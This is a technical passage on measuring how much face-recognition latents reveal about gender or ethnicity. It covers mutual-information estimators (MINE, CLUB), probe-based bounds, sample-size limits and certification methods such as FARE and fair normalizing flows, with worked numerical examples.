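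Real decoders are also worse than the best possible one. Let k₀ be the excess loss of the decoder without the attribute, and k₁ the excess loss of the decoder with it. The measured difference is then

H(C | Z) + k₀ − k₁.

Each excess could be thousands of bits, so the difference can be much larger than one bit, or negative. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound on H(C | Z).

Suppose glasses darken 2,000 pixels, and the latent determines everything about the photograph except whether the person is wearing them. The best decoder loses one bit, because either all the pixels are dark or none are. A decoder that predicts each pixel separately gives even odds for each one and loses 2,000 bits. Adding the glasses attribute as an input removes that entire loss, although the attribute contains only one bit. Squared error, the usual measure, also treats pixels separately.

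Other measures of similarity to the original have the same weakness when used to test for a particular kind of information. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, *DiffMI* scored 0.33 for structural similarity, where 1 means an identical picture, and an older method with blurrier results scored 0.56. Yet recognition networks matched about 95% of the faces from each method to the right person. The tester has to measure an attribute directly to find out whether it survived.

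### Information hidden in generated pictures

People can miss information that a network has hidden in a picture. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, where they trained two networks together on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and the other turned maps into photographs. During training, the maps had to look realistic, but the second network also had to recover the original photograph from the map.

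A map doesn't normally contain enough information for that, since many different photographs fit the same map. Yet the second network accurately restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof that was plain grey on the map. The first network had hidden the details in tiny variations between neighbouring pixels. When Chu and colleagues added random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the map, the recovered photograph changed almost as much as it did with much stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also prevented the recovery.

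The same could happen with faces if training requires a second network to recover the original photograph from an edited one. A 70-year-old's face redrawn as a 30-year-old's might look young but still contain the original wrinkles in a form that only a network can detect. Fader Networks' training has no such requirement, so there is less reason to expect hidden signals. If the decoder receives only the latent and a fixed setting, any hidden signal about the original age must come from the latent, so it counts as leakage.

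A tester can look for these signals by training a classifier on the decoded faces, then training and testing another on blurred or compressed copies. If only the first classifier can predict the attribute, the information is probably in fine detail that people can't see. Designers can also try to prevent these hidden signals during training. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) adds a filter to CycleGAN to remove fine detail from generated microscope images of cell nuclei. With the filter, the images were more useful for training a network to outline the nuclei.

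Invisible patterns can also make a reconstruction look more successful than it is. When Wang and colleagues adjusted a generator's random input without their safeguards, ArcFace, the network under attack, matched 99.6% of the reconstructed faces to other photographs of the target, but FaceNet matched only 61.3%. Some of the reconstructions evidently matched because of quirks in ArcFace rather than a resemblance to the person. The same can happen with gender if the classifier used to test the reconstructions was also used to train the generator, so the tester should use a separate classifier.

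## Measuring leakage as mutual information

Mutual information depends only on the latents and the attribute, so it would measure leakage without reference to any particular attack. By contrast, a probe's accuracy also depends on the probe, and a reconstructed face also depends on the decoder. Nobody can compute mutual information exactly for real faces, but testers can estimate or bound it. A claim of blindness needs an upper bound, and most methods give a lower one.

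### From uncertainty to mutual information

The uncertainty about an attribute before anyone sees the latent is its entropy,

H(C) = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c),

where the sum runs over the attribute's values. After someone sees a latent z, the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities P(c | z). Its average over all latents is H(C | Z), and the mutual information is the reduction:

I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z).

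Encoder B from the first section outputs two numbers, which are equal for a woman and unequal for a man. Together they have 1 bit of mutual information with gender, the maximum, although the first number alone has zero.

Suppose half of an encoder's latents make it 60% likely that the face is a woman's, and the other half make it 40% likely. In both cases, the uncertainty about gender falls from 1 bit to 0.971 bits, so the mutual information is 0.029 bits. Any variation in these probabilities between latents lowers the average uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero only if every latent gives the same probabilities, which is what blindness means. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* that correlation lacks this property because it misses nonlinear relationships.

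By the data processing inequality, processing a latent z cannot raise its mutual information with the attribute if the processing uses no other information about the person. Anyone holding z could run the same processing, so whatever the output reveals about the attribute could already be learned from z. The inequality also applies to the encoder, so a latent never reveals more about gender than the photograph does.

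Reversible processing leaves the mutual information unchanged, because neither the processing nor its inverse can increase it. Rotating the latents, rescaling them or squeezing them into a tiny region therefore removes no information, even if it makes a probe less accurate. If the whole encoder is invertible, its latents contain exactly as much information about gender, age or ethnicity as the photographs do. To reduce the mutual information, an encoder has to discard information or add randomness.

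### The lower bound from a probe

Most probes output a probability q(c | z) for each value of the attribute. A probe's log loss is the average of −log₂ q for the correct value. Öztürk and colleagues prove that any probe's expected log loss gives a lower bound:

I(C; Z) ≥ H(C) − log loss.

The log loss equals H(C | Z) plus a gap, which is the average of

Σ P(c | z) log₂ [P(c | z) / q(c | z)]

over all latents. The gap measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right.

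Poor calibration can make the bound much looser. Suppose a probe is right about 60% of faces. If it always assigns 60% probability to its answer, its log loss is 0.971 bits and the bound is 0.029 bits. If it always assigns 99%, its log loss is 2.67 bits and the bound is −1.67 bits, which is useless. The tester can fix this by recalibrating the probabilities on a separate group of people.

The log loss has to come from people outside the probe's training data, and the entropy and log loss have to refer to the same mix of groups. Suppose 90% of the test pictures show men, and a probe ignores the latent and always gives "man" a probability of 90%. Its log loss is 0.469 bits. The entropy of this mix is also 0.469 bits, so the bound on leakage should be zero. A tester who instead used 1 bit, the entropy for equal groups, would report 0.531 bits of leakage from a latent that might be blind.

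### Converting accuracy into bits

Many studies report only accuracy. Fano's inequality converts it into a bound on the mutual information. Imagine someone who has the probe's guess and wants to know the true group. They need to learn whether the guess is wrong and, if so, which of the other groups is right. With k groups and an error rate e, this takes at most

h(e) + e log₂(k − 1)

bits on average, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. H(C | Z) can't be larger than this. Balanced accuracy is the accuracy in a population where all groups are equally common, so the formula applies to it directly, with H(C) equal to 1 bit for gender and 2 bits for four ethnic groups.

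| Probe result from earlier sections | Balanced accuracy | Mutual information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, unprotected ArcFace templates | 96.0% | 0.76 of 1 bit |
| Gender, 42 leading principal components | 70.7% | 0.13 of 1 bit |
| Gender, highest score that counts as near chance | 52.5% | 0.002 of 1 bit |
| Ethnicity, unprotected ArcFace templates | 90.0% | 1.37 of 2 bits |
| Ethnicity, one TEMPER setting, probes trained on VGGFace2 | 36.2% | 0.04 of 2 bits |
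| Ethnicity, same setting, probes trained on half of RFW | 53.4% | 0.26 of 2 bits |

Fano's bound can be much too low because accuracy records only which group the probe favours, not how confident it is. The earlier example in which a single number follows a wider bell curve for men than for women illustrates the difference:

| Probe | Balanced accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted logistic regression, which gives even odds | 50% | 0 bits |
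| Best possible rule, using only its accuracy | 66.1% | 0.08 bits |
| Same rule, using the exact probabilities | 66.1% | 0.13 bits |

The last figure is the true mutual information. The difference can be much greater when accuracy is close to chance. In the earlier example, where a latent reveals the gender of one person in twenty and nothing about the rest, the mutual information is 0.05 bits, but Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only 0.0018 bits from the accuracy of 52.5%. A study that reports log loss as well as accuracy can therefore expose such a leak.

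### The bound that blindness needs

To show that an encoder is nearly blind, a tester must establish that the mutual information is below some small value. A natural way to choose this value is to ask how accurate the best possible classifier could be.

That accuracy depends on the total variation distance T, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' latents fall in the same region. With two groups, the best balanced accuracy is 1/2 + T/2. The link with mutual information is Pinsker's inequality, which is simplest in nats, the units that result from using natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.693 nats). For two equally common groups, it implies

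T ≤ √(2I).

If the two groups' distributions are a total variation distance T apart, each is T/2 from their average. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence of each distribution from the average is at least 2 × (T/2)², or T²/2. The mutual information is the average of these two divergences, so it is also at least T²/2.

An accuracy of 52.5% corresponds to T = 0.05. To rule out a higher accuracy from the mutual information alone, the tester must know that the mutual information is at most 0.00125 nats, or 0.0018 bits. Fano's inequality gave the same figure for 52.5%, because for two balanced groups the inequalities are almost identical at such small values. With a mutual information of only 0.01 bits, the bound would still permit an accuracy of 55.9%, and with 0.1 bits it would permit 68.6%.

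No probe can supply this upper bound. The tester observes the log loss, which is the sum of H(C | Z) and the gap, but cannot separate the two. A log loss of 1 bit on gender could mean that the latent contains no information about gender and the probe is perfect, or that the probe missed information that is there, as logistic regression does on encoder B. A reliable upper bound has to come from something the tester knows about the encoder, such as the noise it adds.

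### MINE

Belghazi and colleagues estimate mutual information with a neural network, a method they call MINE. It compares real pairs, each consisting of a latent and the same face's label, with pairs in which the labels have been shuffled among the faces. If latent and label are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Take a batch of latents with their correct labels, and make a second batch by shuffling the labels.
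2. Let a network give each pair a score, T(z, c).
3. Calculate the average score of the real pairs minus the natural logarithm of the average of e^T over the shuffled pairs.
4. Adjust the network to increase this difference, and repeat with new batches.

A theorem by Donsker and Varadhan shows that, with exact averages, the difference is at most the mutual information in nats for every scoring function, and that the best function reaches it. For encoder B, suppose the network gives a score of a to pairs in which the label fits the latent, and 0 to the others. All the real pairs fit, but only half the shuffled ones do, so the estimate is a − ln[(eᵃ + 1)/2]. This is 0.38 nats when a is 1 and 0.69 when a is 5, and it approaches the true value of 0.693 as a increases.

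With a finite sample, the estimate can exceed the mutual information. A network that memorised everyone's gender could achieve the same scores on its training pairs even if the latents were blind, and the estimate would approach a full bit. As with a probe, the tester should use new people for the final estimate. Even then, rare shuffled pairs with very high scores may account for most of the average of e^T. If the sample misses them, the estimate will be too high.

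For gender or ethnicity, MINE adds little to an ordinary probe. If the score is ln[q(c | z) / P(c)], where q is any probe's output, the MINE formula reduces to H(C) minus the probe's log loss. Like a probe that performs at chance, an estimate near zero doesn't rule out leakage, because a better network might have found more.

Training an encoder to lower a MINE estimate therefore has the same drawback as training it against an adversary.

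### CLUB

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, wanted an upper bound for this reason. Their method also compares real and shuffled pairs, but it starts with a network that predicts the attribute:

1. Train the network to output a probability q(c | z) for each value of the attribute.
2. Average log q over the real pairs.
3. Average log q over the shuffled pairs, and subtract the result from the first average.
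4. If the aim is to hide the attribute, adjust the encoder to make the difference smaller, then return to the first step.

Cheng and colleagues prove that if q gives the true probabilities, the difference is at least the mutual information, and equals it only when latent and attribute are independent. The bound can be loose. Suppose each latent indicates the correct gender with 96% probability, for women and men alike. The mutual information is 0.76 bits, but CLUB gives 2.1 bits, more than twice the initial uncertainty of 1 bit. If the probability is 52.5%, CLUB gives 0.0036 bits. This is about double the true value, but would be accurate enough to be useful.

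In practice q is a trained network, so the guarantee depends on how good the network is. Cheng and colleagues show that CLUB remains an upper bound if the divergence from the real pairs to the distribution the network implies is no greater than the divergence from the shuffled pairs to that distribution. When this condition fails, CLUB may underestimate the mutual information, but if the gap between q and the true probabilities is known to be below some limit, the error is below that limit too.

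This is the same gap that prevents a probe from giving an upper bound. A tester who knew the size of the gap could subtract it from the log loss and calculate the mutual information without CLUB. If the network is a logistic regression and the latents come from encoder B, q is 50% for every pair, so both averages are the same and CLUB gives zero, although the latent reveals gender completely.

### What a finite sample can show

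*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on any method that estimates a lower bound on mutual information from samples. Suppose the method takes N independent samples and its bound is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. Then, at least 96% of the time, the bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. With 3.1 million samples, the number of labelled photographs in VGGFace2, the limit is about 35 nats, or 50 bits.

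The proof resembles the birthday problem. If a distribution has far more than N² rare values, a sample of N will probably not contain any of them twice. The sample then looks like one from a distribution with only about N² values, whose entropy is about 2 ln N. A lower bound that is safe for both distributions therefore can't exceed about 2 ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' theorem about how many samples MINE needs. The number grows exponentially, not polynomially, with the size of the scores.

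The limit is a serious problem when measuring how much a latent reveals about the whole photograph, because the answer could be thousands of bits. It hardly matters for gender, where the mutual information is at most 0.69 nats, or for four ethnic groups, where it is at most 1.39 nats.

The hard part with such attributes is confirming a value near zero. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, worked out how many samples it takes to distinguish a mutual information of zero from one of at least ε when both quantities have finitely many values. If there are m possible latents and k groups, with m at least as large as k, the number of samples needed in the worst case is roughly the smaller of

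m^(3/4) k^(1/4) / ε and m^(2/3) k^(1/3) / ε^(4/3).

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the test only has to be right two times in three.

A latent of 20 numbers, each either "high" or "low", has about a million possible values (m). With two groups and ε at 0.00125 nats, the formula gives a sample size of about 31 million photographs. Each extra number in the latent multiplies this by about 1.6 or 1.7, so a 512-number latent would need far more photographs than anyone could collect. Continuous latents have infinitely many possible values, and no number of photographs is enough unless the tester assumes something about the shape of the distributions.

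A tester who already has a probe that is 52.5% accurate needs only a few thousand people to detect a leak. Ruling out a leak takes more people because the tester must exclude every pattern that the probe might have missed.

### What a limited reader can extract

Some measures count only the information that a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, can extract from the latent. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines this usable information as the family's lowest expected log loss without the latent minus its lowest expected log loss with it. If the family contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information.

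When the family of predictors is restricted, processing the latent can increase its usable information. Encoder B's two numbers give a linear classifier no usable information, but replacing them with one number that shows whether they are equal gives it the full bit. An encrypted latent has almost no usable information for predictors that can't break the encryption, and decrypting the latent restores it. For a restricted family, usable information is also easier to estimate from samples than mutual information.

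Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also account for how much training data a probe needs. In their setup, two people have the same latents, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first block of labels uncompressed. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode and decode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until none are left. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

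The table compares two imaginary latents for 10,000 people, half of them women. It gives the average number of bits per label.

| Labels sent | First latent | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next 900 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Last 9,000 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Total for all 10,000 | 2,620 bits | 3,682 bits |

A probe trained on all the data would perform almost equally well on the two latents. The description length shows that the first is more vulnerable to an attacker who has only a few hundred labelled templates.

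Unlike mutual information, these measures describe only what the chosen type of probe can extract. A description length close to 10,000 bits means only that this type of probe learned little from this amount of data.

### Using the estimates on faces

The Deep Variational Privacy Funnel applies a general model, the privacy funnel, to face recognition. The model assumes that the designer knows which attribute to hide. *Variational Leakage* (Atashin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who doesn't know which attribute an attacker will want. The designer can still limit I(X; Z), the total information the latent contains about the photograph, because a latent computed from the photograph alone cannot reveal more about an attribute than about the photograph.

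One experiment on CelebA trained encoders to preserve gender while penalising the total information, then trained an attacker to predict heavy makeup from the latents. The attacker's accuracy and a MINE estimate of the leakage both fell as the penalty increased, and shorter latents leaked less. Their agreement only weakly supports either measure, because both come from networks trained on labelled latents and might miss the same pattern.

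Limiting the total information in the latent puts an upper bound on what it can reveal about gender. The encoder adds Gaussian noise of known size, which makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on I(X; Z) for a given collection of photographs. But telling the 3,531 people in IJB-C apart takes about 11.8 bits, and gender accounts for at most one, so a limit loose enough for recognition would also allow the latent to reveal gender completely.

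Öztürk and colleagues retrained the Deep Variational Privacy Funnel and tested it with new probes. In the version that follows the published description, gender leakage stayed above 70% whatever the privacy weight, so by Fano's inequality at least 0.12 bits of information about gender remained. They measured leakage on templates decoded from the latents, whereas the original study measured it on the latents themselves. The retrained models' latents must reveal at least as much about gender as the templates, by the data processing inequality.

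*Enhancing Soft Biometric Face Template Privacy with Mutual Information-Based Image Attacks* (Rezgui, Strisciuglio and Veldhuis) uses CLUB to alter photographs before they reach an ArcFace network. The method trains a CLUB estimator on ArcFace templates and gender labels, then changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the estimate. This greatly reduced the accuracy of a gender classifier trained on unaltered photographs, but classifiers trained on altered ones did much better. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of three such classifiers on each dataset, at the perturbation that hid gender best.

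| Dataset | Before | After | Mutual information after is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 84.96% | 75.93% | 0.20 bits |
| AgeDB | 93.36% | 87.02% | 0.44 bits |
| ColorFeret | 94.60% | 76.46% | 0.21 bits |

Recognition became only slightly less accurate. On LFW, for example, the equal error rate rose from 0.48% to 0.62%. But all three sets of templates were still far from blind.

Stronger perturbations often made gender easier to predict than it was from the unaltered templates. Rezgui and colleagues suggest that the new classifiers learned to detect the noise. The improved prediction doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the perturbation was calculated using each person's true gender label. The change to a woman's photograph can therefore differ systematically from the change to a man's, which adds information about gender to the template.

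In *TraceDiffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026) built CLUB into the training of an identity encoder. They needed a latent that identifies people without recording any of CelebA's 40 attributes, so that they could steer an image generator away from a person's identity while keeping those attributes. They increased the weight of the CLUB penalty gradually over the first ten passes through the data so that the encoder could first learn to tell people apart. They then froze the encoder and trained a logistic regression to predict each attribute from the latent. The table gives results for people who were not in the training data. The last column shows how often the most similar latent belonged to the same person.

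| Numbers in the latent | CLUB penalty | Average AUROC for the attributes | Same person found first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | No | 0.890 | 80.8% |
| 512 | Yes | 0.840 | 78.4% |
| 64 | No | 0.849 | 78.7% |
| 64 | Yes | 0.678 | 75.5% |
| 32 | No | 0.815 | 73.9% |
| 32 | Yes | 0.640 | 71.8% |

CLUB clearly helped with short latents and reduced identification performance only a little. But the best result is still well above 0.5, and above the 0.55 limit that Dombrowski and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper to decide whether an encoder passes. At least one attribute must have an AUROC of 0.640 or more. Some cut-off on that probe's score gives a balanced accuracy of at least 57.6%, which implies at least 0.017 bits of mutual information in a balanced population. That is about nine times the 0.0018 bits that would rule out an accuracy above 52.5%. The probes were also linear, so a neural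 network might recover more information.

Making the penalty five times heavier did not reduce the leakage further. For 64-number latents, the average AUROC rose from 0.678 to 0.714. When Dombrowski and colleagues also trained the CLUB estimator for more steps, the AUROC fell to 0.637, but the encoder's top match was the right person only 8.9% of the time.

In a separate experiment, the encoder received compressed versions of the photographs. When the latent had 512 numbers, adding the CLUB penalty increased the average AUROC from 0.819 to 0.876. Dombrowski and colleagues say that estimators of this kind are known to work less well with long latents, which may explain the increase.

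## Guarantees that cover every possible classifier

To claim that an attribute is absent from a latent, or that its leakage is below a stated level, a tester needs an upper limit on the accuracy of the best possible classifier. With two groups, that accuracy is 1/2 + T/2, where T is the total variation distance between the groups' latents. A proven upper limit on T is called a certificate, and it covers every possible classifier.

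Most certificates come from research on fair decisions. There, T is the largest gap that any decision rule using the latent could create between two groups' chances of an outcome, such as getting a loan. A certificate that limits this gap to 0.05 also limits balanced accuracy to 52.5%.

### Why a sample cannot certify an ordinary encoder

A tester who knew the exact probability of every latent in each group could calculate T directly, but testers have only a sample of photographs. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (Gitiaux and Rangwala, 2020) proves that no sample is large enough if the latent has unlimited possible values and the tester assumes nothing about the data.

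Their proof imagines K equally common latents and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether all the photographs with that latent show women or men. The latent then fully reveals gender, so the best possible classifier is always right. But a classifier trained on n photographs knows only the latents in its sample and has to guess the rest. The probability that a new photograph has an unseen latent is

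(1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

With a billion possible latents and 3.1 million photographs, this is 99.7%, so no training method could do better than about 50.2% on average. An ordinary encoder outputs continuous numbers and might give every photograph a different latent, in which case K has no limit.

Real latents are easier to work with, because faces with similar latents tend to share a gender. But to use this in a proof, the tester has to assume a limit on how quickly the mix of women and men can change as the latent changes. The alternative is to change the encoder.

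### Allowing only a few outputs

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), in *FARE*, restrict the encoder to k possible outputs. The tester can then count how many women and men receive each one. Suppose an encoder has four outputs:

| Output | Share of women | Share of men | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

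The best classifier names whichever group receives the output more often. Its balanced accuracy is half the sum of the larger shares,

½ Σ max(p₀(z), p₁(z)) = ½ × 1.05 = 52.5%.

These shares come from a sample, so the true ones may differ more. FARE allows for this in three steps, each with its own set of people:

1. Calculate a confidence interval for the proportion of women in the whole population.
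2. For each output, calculate a confidence interval for the proportion of women among the people who receive it. The end of the interval furthest from an even split gives the highest accuracy the best classifier might have on that output.
3. Average these accuracies, weighted by how common each output is, and add an allowance for sampling error in the weights.

In their experiments, Jovanović and colleagues accept a 5% risk that the final limit is too low, and assign most of this risk to the second step. If women and men are known to be equally common, the first step is unnecessary. The four-output encoder would then get the following limits, assuming that the sample shares match the table:

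| People in each of the last two sets | Certified limit on balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.0% |
| 10,000 | 55.2% |
| 100,000 | 53.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 52.8% |

The procedure assumes independent samples, so a certificate for faces should use only one photograph of each person. VGGFace2, with its 8,631 people, would then supply only 8,631 samples. Jovanović and colleagues obtained much tighter limits when they repeated their dataset up to 32 times, but they warn that those limits do not apply to the original data.

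Jovanović and colleagues list five requirements for a practical certificate:

- It holds with high probability for the particular sample collected, and not just on average over many samples.
- It is valid for a finite sample.
- It assumes nothing about the distribution of the data.
- It covers every classifier, including types that the designer did not consider.
- Someone has calculated it on real data and obtained a limit that rules something out.

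FARE meets all five, but its certificate applies only to the population the sample came from. For an attribute with more than two values, such as ethnicity, the tester can certify each pair of groups separately and divide the 5% risk among the pairs. To limit conditional leakage, the tester can run the procedure separately for each value of the other label.

### Why the limit loosens as outputs are added

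Jovanović and colleagues' own encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no tests and gives everyone who reaches the same end point the same output. They choose tests that separate people by the label to be predicted but keep the groups mixed. In one tree with six outputs, one output meant that the person was over 24, had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science.

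An experiment on Californian census data aimed to hide sex while predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. The table gives results for a version that favoured hiding sex and one that favoured predicting income. The limits are converted to balanced accuracy.

| Most outputs allowed | Income accuracy, favouring privacy | Limit on sex | Income accuracy, favouring income | Limit on sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
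| 3 | 73.5% | 51.4% | 78.6% | 56.9% |
| 8 | 77.3% | 52.1% | 80.2% | 58.2% |
| 20 | 77.4% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 65.2% |

Some of the increase may be real leakage, because splitting an output in two can never reduce leakage. The rest comes from having fewer people to count for each output. Suppose a sample of 10,000 people is divided equally among the outputs, with exactly as many women as men for each one. The limit would be about 53% with four outputs, 64% with 64 and 96% with 1,024, even though the sample shows no sign of leakage.

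This is a serious problem for face recognition, which needs many outputs. Two people with the same output always match, so an encoder with k outputs has a false match rate of at least 1/k. Reaching a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes at least 1,000 outputs. With that many, FARE's second step would need nearly 7 million people to bring the limit down to 52.5%, even if every output had exactly equal numbers of women and men.

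Building the latent from several small codes does not avoid this problem. Three codes with ten values each make 1,000 possible outputs, and the tester has to count all the combinations. Certifying each code separately would miss leakage like that of encoder B from the first section, whose two numbers each look blind to gender but together reveal it.

FARE's certificate applies to any encoder with a limited number of outputs, so it could cover a system that replaces each face template with the most similar of k typical templates. Jovanović and colleagues tried this kind of grouping, called k-means clustering, on the census data. It leaked far more than their trees and had much looser limits, because clustering does not use the attribute.

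They also checked one certificate on health records, where the hidden attribute was whether a person was over 60. The limit was a gap of 0.391, or 69.6% balanced accuracy. They trained 24 more classifiers on the same outputs, half of them to maximize the gap, and all stayed below the limit. This test could have exposed a mistake in the calculation, although the proof does not depend on it.

### Encoders whose densities can be calculated

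Another approach keeps the latent continuous but assumes that the designer knows how the original data are distributed in each group. For an ordinary network, this is still not enough to calculate the latent's probability density, because many inputs can lead to the same latent and the calculation would require finding all of them.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, avoid this by using invertible networks, one for each group. Each latent z comes from exactly one possible input in each group, and the density is

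p(z | c) = p(x | c) × |det(∂x/∂z)|,

where x is the input that group c's network turns into z. The last factor accounts for stretching. If a network doubles all distances along a line, for instance, the density halves. Training brings the two groups' densities together. The best possible classifier simply picks the group with the higher density at z, so its accuracy can be measured instead of guessed from a trained probe.

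Balunović and colleagues illustrate the method with points in a plane. One group forms clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label to preserve is whether a point's two coordinates have the same sign. Reversing both signs for the second group makes the groups' distributions identical, and the sign of the first coordinate then gives the label. They also ran ordinary adversarial training on this problem 100 times with different random seeds, and it rarely hid the group completely.

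The ranking encoder described earlier is a simple case of the same idea. Like that encoder, these networks need a person's group as an input before they can encode that person's data.

The weak point is the assumption that the densities are known. If the designer has to estimate them, the guarantee covers the estimates and not the real population. Suppose face widths follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 6 mm and a mean of 130 mm for women and 138 mm for men. An encoder that subtracts each group's mean is blind to gender. If the designer wrongly estimates the men's mean as 137 mm, the calculated maximum accuracy for any classifier will still be 50%. But the men's and women's latents will differ by 1 mm on average, and the best classifier will be right 53.3% of the time.

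In Balunović and colleagues' experiments on tables of personal data, the limits calculated from estimated densities held for the adversaries they tried. Density is much harder to estimate for photographs, which may contain 196,608 numbers each, and even the 512 numbers in a face template are a lot. Jovanović and colleagues point out that estimating a density with high confidence usually requires restrictive assumptions about how smooth it is.

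### Adding noise to the latent

Gitiaux and Rangwala show that adding noise to a continuous latent can make certification possible. If the noise follows a bell curve of known size, the tester can estimate each group's density by placing a bell curve on each of that group's sampled latents and averaging the curves. An "auditor" then classifies new latents by comparing the two groups' averages. The noise blurs fine patterns that a sample could miss, which limits how much worse the auditor can be than the best possible classifier.

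For latents no longer than length L, noise with standard deviation σ, and samples of n₀ women and n₁ men, they prove that the expected shortfall in balanced accuracy is at most

e^(L²/2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁).

Jovanović and colleagues object that L is generally too hard to compute for a neural network. A system can avoid this problem by rescaling face templates to unit length before adding the noise, which makes L equal to 1. With 5,000 women and 5,000 men, the shortfall is then at most 4.7 percentage points if σ is 1 and 20.9 if σ is 0.5, but the bound is useless if σ is 0.25.

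But noise with a standard deviation of 1 is more than 20 times as large as a typical number in a 512-number template, so two noisy copies of one person's template would be barely more alike than noisy copies of two strangers' templates. The bound also applies to the average over possible samples, so it does not meet the first of the five requirements.

The noise made the auditor more reliable in tests. Gitiaux and Rangwala compared the auditor's result with that of a new neural network trained on the finished latents. They used two datasets. The first was a set of points arranged in two spirals, and the attribute was the spiral each point came from. The second was a set of small black-and-white pictures of shapes, and the attribute was the shape. The table gives the gap measured by the auditor and by the network, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation).

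| Data | Training method | Gap found by the auditor | Gap found by a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | Adversary, no noise | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Spirals | Noise | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Shapes | Adversary, no noise | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Shapes | Noise | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Even with noise, the new network found a larger gap than the auditor did in both tests. The auditor's score is therefore an upper limit only after the tester adds the amount by which the auditor may have underestimated the gap.

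### A noise bound that needs no sample

Information theory gives a simpler limit if the noise is independent in each coordinate and equally large for every photograph. Write V for the variance of a coordinate across photographs before the noise, and σ² for the variance of the noise. The mutual information in nats is then at most

I(C; Z) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ ½ Σ ln(1 + V/σ²),

where the sum runs over the coordinates. The first inequality comes from the previous section. The second holds because, for a given variance, a bell curve has the highest possible entropy.

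If the encoder clips every coordinate to between −b and b before adding the noise, V is at most b² for any population. The limit then holds for every classifier, without any sample or assumption about the faces. However, with 22 coordinates, lowering the limit to 0.00125 nats, which rules out a gender accuracy above 52.5%, would take noise with a standard deviation about 94 times b. That much noise would leave almost no information about identity either.

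The formula also protects only the noisy latent, so it has the same loophole as the TEMPER variant described earlier, which hid gender in a noisy sample but released the average. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.135, and one coordinate's average has the same magnitude for everyone but is positive for women and negative for men.

| Average for women and men | Limit for the noisy sample | Gender information in the released average |
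|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.31 bits | 1 bit |
| ±0.01 | 0.0039 bits | 1 bit |
| ±0.001 | 0.00004 bits | 1 bit |

A designer can make the limit as small as they like by shrinking the averages, but the signs of the averages still reveal everyone's gender. Öztürk and colleagues found that, at one privacy weight, a new neural network predicted gender from the TEMPER variant's released averages with 82.3% balanced accuracy.

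To keep the guarantee, the system has to release the noisy sample and limit how many samples it draws from the same photograph. With r independent samples, V/σ² in the formula becomes rV/σ².

### Inferring a guarantee from a trained adversary

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, propose a method called FRG, which lets the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. It works with continuous latents and has four steps:

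1. Train an encoder on one part of the data.
2. Train an adversary to predict the attribute from its latents.
3. Measure the adversary's gap on people held back from both, and calculate a confidence interval.
4. Return the encoder if the upper end of the interval is within the chosen limit. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

Luo and colleagues prove that this guarantees the limit for every classifier, but only if the adversary is the best one possible. In practice they use a trained neural network, which may fall short of that. The confidence interval covers chance error in measuring one classifier's score, but not how much better another classifier might do.

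The error can be large. On the templates described earlier, Öztürk and colleagues' neural network scored 50.0% on gender, while a nearest-neighbours probe scored 64.3%. With one template from each of about 3,500 people, a 90% confidence interval around the network's gap of zero would reach about 0.03. The encoder would therefore pass FRG's test at a limit of 0.04, even though the true gap was probably about 0.29 or more. Testing more people would narrow the interval but would not improve the network.

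A guarantee for the adversary therefore can't be extended to every classifier unless someone can show that the adversary is close to optimal. Luo and colleagues list this as an assumption. In their experiments, FRG kept the gap within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs, including when new classifiers tried to predict the attribute. But these classifiers were also neural networks, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of attack.

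They also tried a version that replaces the adversary with an upper bound on mutual information. This removes the unsound step, but the bound was very loose. When they asked for a gap of at most 0.2, the method pushed the gap close to zero and made the latents much less useful. They report that FARE's limits are often several times larger than the gap a user wants. Because FARE's limits cover every classifier, they are still more informative than FRG's.

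### What researchers have tested the certificates on

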